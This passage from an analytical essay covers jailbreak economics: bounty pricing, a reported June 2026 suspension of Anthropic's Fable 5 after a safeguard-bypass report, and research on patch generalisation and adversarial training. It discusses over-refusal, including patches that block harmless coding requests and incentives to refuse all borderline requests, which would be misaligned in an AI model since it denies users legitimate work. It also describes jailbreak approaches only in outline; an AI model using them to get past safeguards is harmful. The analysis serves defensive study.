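| Capability gain | How much the jailbreak adds to other available tools | Value of each use |
| Breadth | How many harmful tasks it works for | Number of uses |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much skill and repetition an attack takes | Effort per use |
| Discoverability | How easily someone can obtain it | Effort of the search |

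A provider can also pay people to report the jailbreaks they find. In the example with ten uses a day and a seven-day patch, the jailbreak is worth $600, so a reward of more than $600 makes reporting the better choice for someone who cares only about money. A reward above $700 makes searching profitable, which will attract more searchers. The provider gains from this if most of them report their jailbreaks without also selling them.

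Fast patches do little against someone who needs only one valuable answer. FAR.AI's lower estimate of $14,000 for a universal jailbreak of the strictest models corresponds to 2,800 uses at $5 each. A misuser who values a single answer at $50,000 will pay that even if the provider fixes the problem the next day. To stop them, the provider has to make the search more expensive or detect the attempts before one succeeds.

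### The suspension of Fable 5

The events that preceded the patch of June 2026 began on Tuesday 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. On Thursday evening, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, Amazon gave US officials a report on how its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

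Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the government spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, but no details of the threat. At about 5:30 p.m. the White House sent a letter imposing export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone that night.

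The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with the new filter. By Anthropic's figures, the filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* points out that users had already complained that the model was too restrictive.

Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor. The researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It concluded that the technique had only bypassed the filters within their safety margin, where they block work that is probably harmless.

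The government treated the report as evidence of a national security threat. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the controls by fixing the problem or pausing access. An official said other models did not pose the same threat because they did not exceed the level Mythos had set.

Katie Moussouris, a security expert who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon paper at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argues that there was no bypass. Fable 5 had refused a direct request for a security review but had helped with ordinary repair work, which defenders need every day. She wrote that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse for defence. Moussouris told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in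 Willison, 2026).

The two sides disagree partly because Anthropic and Moussouris looked at what the technique had produced, while the officials seem to have worried about what else the model could do if its safeguards failed. On the narrower question, the evidence favours Anthropic, because an answer that a much weaker model also gives adds little danger. But Anthropic ran the comparisons with weaker models itself and had a strong interest in the result. The officials Axios quoted offered no technical evidence that the technique could unlock more.

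Moussouris's prediction about the patch was half right. Anthropic blocked the technique, but the patch also caused more false refusals for legitimate programmers. If other models give the same help, it also prevented very little harm. Suppose the patch wrongly flags one more request in every thousand, and one misuse does as much harm as 200 lost answers. Over a million coding requests, programmers would lose 1,000 answers, so the patch would have to prevent at least five misuses to make up for them. Misuses that move to another chatbot don't count as prevented.

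### Punishing visible failures

By intervening, the government becomes a third player in the game, which sees only some failures and can punish the provider for them. In the running example, suppose the provider expects an extra loss for every misuser who gets an answer, equal to the chance that the case becomes public times the penalty. The provider can use the usual filter, which flags 95% of misusers and 5% of legitimate users, or the stricter one, which flags 99% and 15%.

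| Expected penalty per misuse | Total with usual filter | Total with stricter filter | Refuse everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,405 | 8,215 | 0 |
| 50 | 8,155 | 8,165 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3,405 | 7,215 | 0 |
| 9,000 | −36,595 | −785 | 0 |

The stricter filter stops four more misusers and turns away 990 more legitimate users. An expected penalty of 50, a quarter of the harm from one misuse, is enough to make that filter the better choice. If the expected penalty is 9,000, the provider should refuse every borderline request.

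A penalty can improve the policy if the provider had been ignoring part of the harm. If a misuse does 250 units of harm and the provider counts only 200, a penalty of 50 corrects the mistake. A penalty can make the policy worse if it exceeds the neglected harm or depends on how an answer looks. Suppose one in 10,000 answers to legitimate users leads to an alarming report and a loss of 20,000 for the provider. The average loss is then 2 per answer, twice what the answer is worth. The provider should refuse such requests even if it is certain the user is legitimate, so verified access won't help unless the third player also accepts the verification.

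The public also hears far more about successful jailbreaks than about failed ones. Wolitzky describes a model by Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn in which customers learn about a firm's quality only from breakdowns. In the model, a firm with a good reputation keeps investing in quality because a breakdown would destroy that reputation, while a firm with a poor reputation stops investing because it has little left to protect. A provider known for weak safeguards may therefore respond less to bad publicity than a careful provider would, even though its system is easier for misusers to exploit.

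Product recalls raise a similar problem, because a recall is a visible failure that makes buyers doubt the firm's effort. In *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation*, Jovanovic finds that a tax on recalls and a steady subsidy would together produce the best possible outcome in his model. The tax gives firms a reason to avoid defects, and the subsidy offsets the burden on firms that stay in business. A government that only punishes a chatbot provider's visible failures imposes the equivalent of the tax without the subsidy, and the provider can avoid punishment by refusing more requests.

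A provider can also avoid penalties by looking for fewer failures. If a tester's report can lead to a suspension within a day, the provider has less reason to invite testers or share their findings. An agreed severity scale would help, because the penalty could then depend on what a jailbreak makes possible instead of how much attention it gets.

### Whether patches generalise

Anthropic's 99% figure applies to the technique in Amazon's report. For a provider that wants to deter misusers, whether the patch also stops similar techniques matters just as much. If a slight variation still works and costs only $70 to find, a misuser recovers that cost after 14 uses instead of 140.

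Wang, Garcia-Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Game*, model this as a contest between an evaluator, who looks for jailbreaks, and a trainer, who trains the model to refuse each one found. In their simplest version, prompts lie on a circle, and the evaluator produces variations by moving around it. If, for example, the circle held 100 variations, with similar ones next to each other, and each patch covered the reported prompt and two neighbours on either side, the trainer would need at least 20 patches to cover them all. With 20 neighbours on either side, three would be enough. Wang and colleagues find that when patches generalise too little, the evaluator can keep finding failures at a steady rate for a long time.

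Experiments on Llama, Qwen and Mistral models suggest that patches made by training on jailbreak prompts are narrow. The training increased refusals mainly for prompts similar to those in the training set. An audit that retests only the reported prompts therefore can't show whether the model has learned a fix that generalises or has just memorised those prompts.

A broad patch has the opposite problem. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, tested four methods that push a model towards refusal by changing its internal activity while it runs. For each of 50 harmful prompts that a model had answered, they wrote 19 harmful variations and ten harmless prompts that shared its wording or structure. These are the averages over four small open models:

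| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Similar harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 30% | 2% |
| AlphaSteer | 80% | 10% |
| AdaSteer | 85% | 17% |
| CAST | 73% | 20% |
| AST | 90% | 48% |

AST, which applies the same push to every prompt, stops more harmful requests than AlphaSteer or CAST, but it refuses almost half of the harmless ones. AlphaSteer stops nearly as many harmful requests and refuses about a fifth as many harmless ones, so a better method can reduce the trade-off considerably. CAST stops fewer harmful requests than AlphaSteer and refuses more harmless ones.

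Ordinary tests can miss this damage. On one Llama model, CAST lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, by only 0.07 percentage points, but it raised refusals of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones by 26.3 points. The resemblance was deliberate, so these rates are a poor guide to everyday use, and a separate filter like Anthropic's may behave differently. The same kind of test would suit any patch. A provider could publish how often its new filter blocks variations of a reported technique and how often it blocks harmless requests that resemble it.

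### Training against an opponent that adapts

A provider can train its model against a second model that keeps looking for weaknesses, instead of waiting for reports. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) train an attacker and a defender at the same time. The attacker gets a harmful or harmless request and rewords it without changing its meaning. The defender should answer the harmless requests and respond to the harmful ones with safe, related information.

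Paulus and colleagues reward the attacker for getting a full answer to a harmful request or a refusal of a harmless one. This trains the defender against both of the errors that matter in the running example. They argue that a zero-sum game would make the attacker's task too easy, because the attacker could win by confusing the defender into writing gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal.

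The table compares two models before and after this training. The harmful requests were attempts to get past safeguards, and the harmless ones only looked suspicious. All come from WildJailbreak, a public collection.

| Model | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 69.6% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after | 8.5% | 94.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B, before | 58.6% | 98.8% |
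| Llama3.1-8B, after | 6.4% | 69.9% |

Both models became much safer, but Llama also began refusing almost a third of the harmless requests. On another set of harmless prompts, Llama became slightly more willing to answer, so the size of this problem depends on the test. In the running example, with the table's rates and no filter, the training is worthwhile for Qwen if a misuse does more than about nine times as much harm as a legitimate answer does good. For Llama, the threshold is about 55 times.

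*CHASE* (2026) found a similar drawback with a different method of adversarial training. Its defender model became more robust against several kinds of attack, including some it hadn't trained on. But it refused more than 70% of safe prompts that involved figurative language, the privacy of fictional characters, or games and stories. Many jailbreaks use fictional settings, and the model had apparently learned to treat fiction as a sign of an attack.

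Paulus and colleagues also tested whether the attacker needs to adapt. When they trained Qwen against an attacker that didn't improve, 16.6% of the harmful requests in WildJailbreak succeeded, compared with 8.5% when they trained it against one that did. On another benchmark, the rates were closer, at 5.1% and 4.7%. Training against an adapting attacker thus seems to help most with attacks unlike those the defender would otherwise meet.

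*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), which takes the rival zero-sum approach, proves that at an equilibrium of its idealised game, the defender responds safely to anything the attacker can write. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium. Paulus and colleagues used three attack methods that adapt to their target against a Qwen model trained by this approach, and between 23% and 40% of harmful requests succeeded. The range for their own Qwen model was 7% to 25%. The highest rate came from attacks that use unreadable strings of text, which the model's training had not covered.
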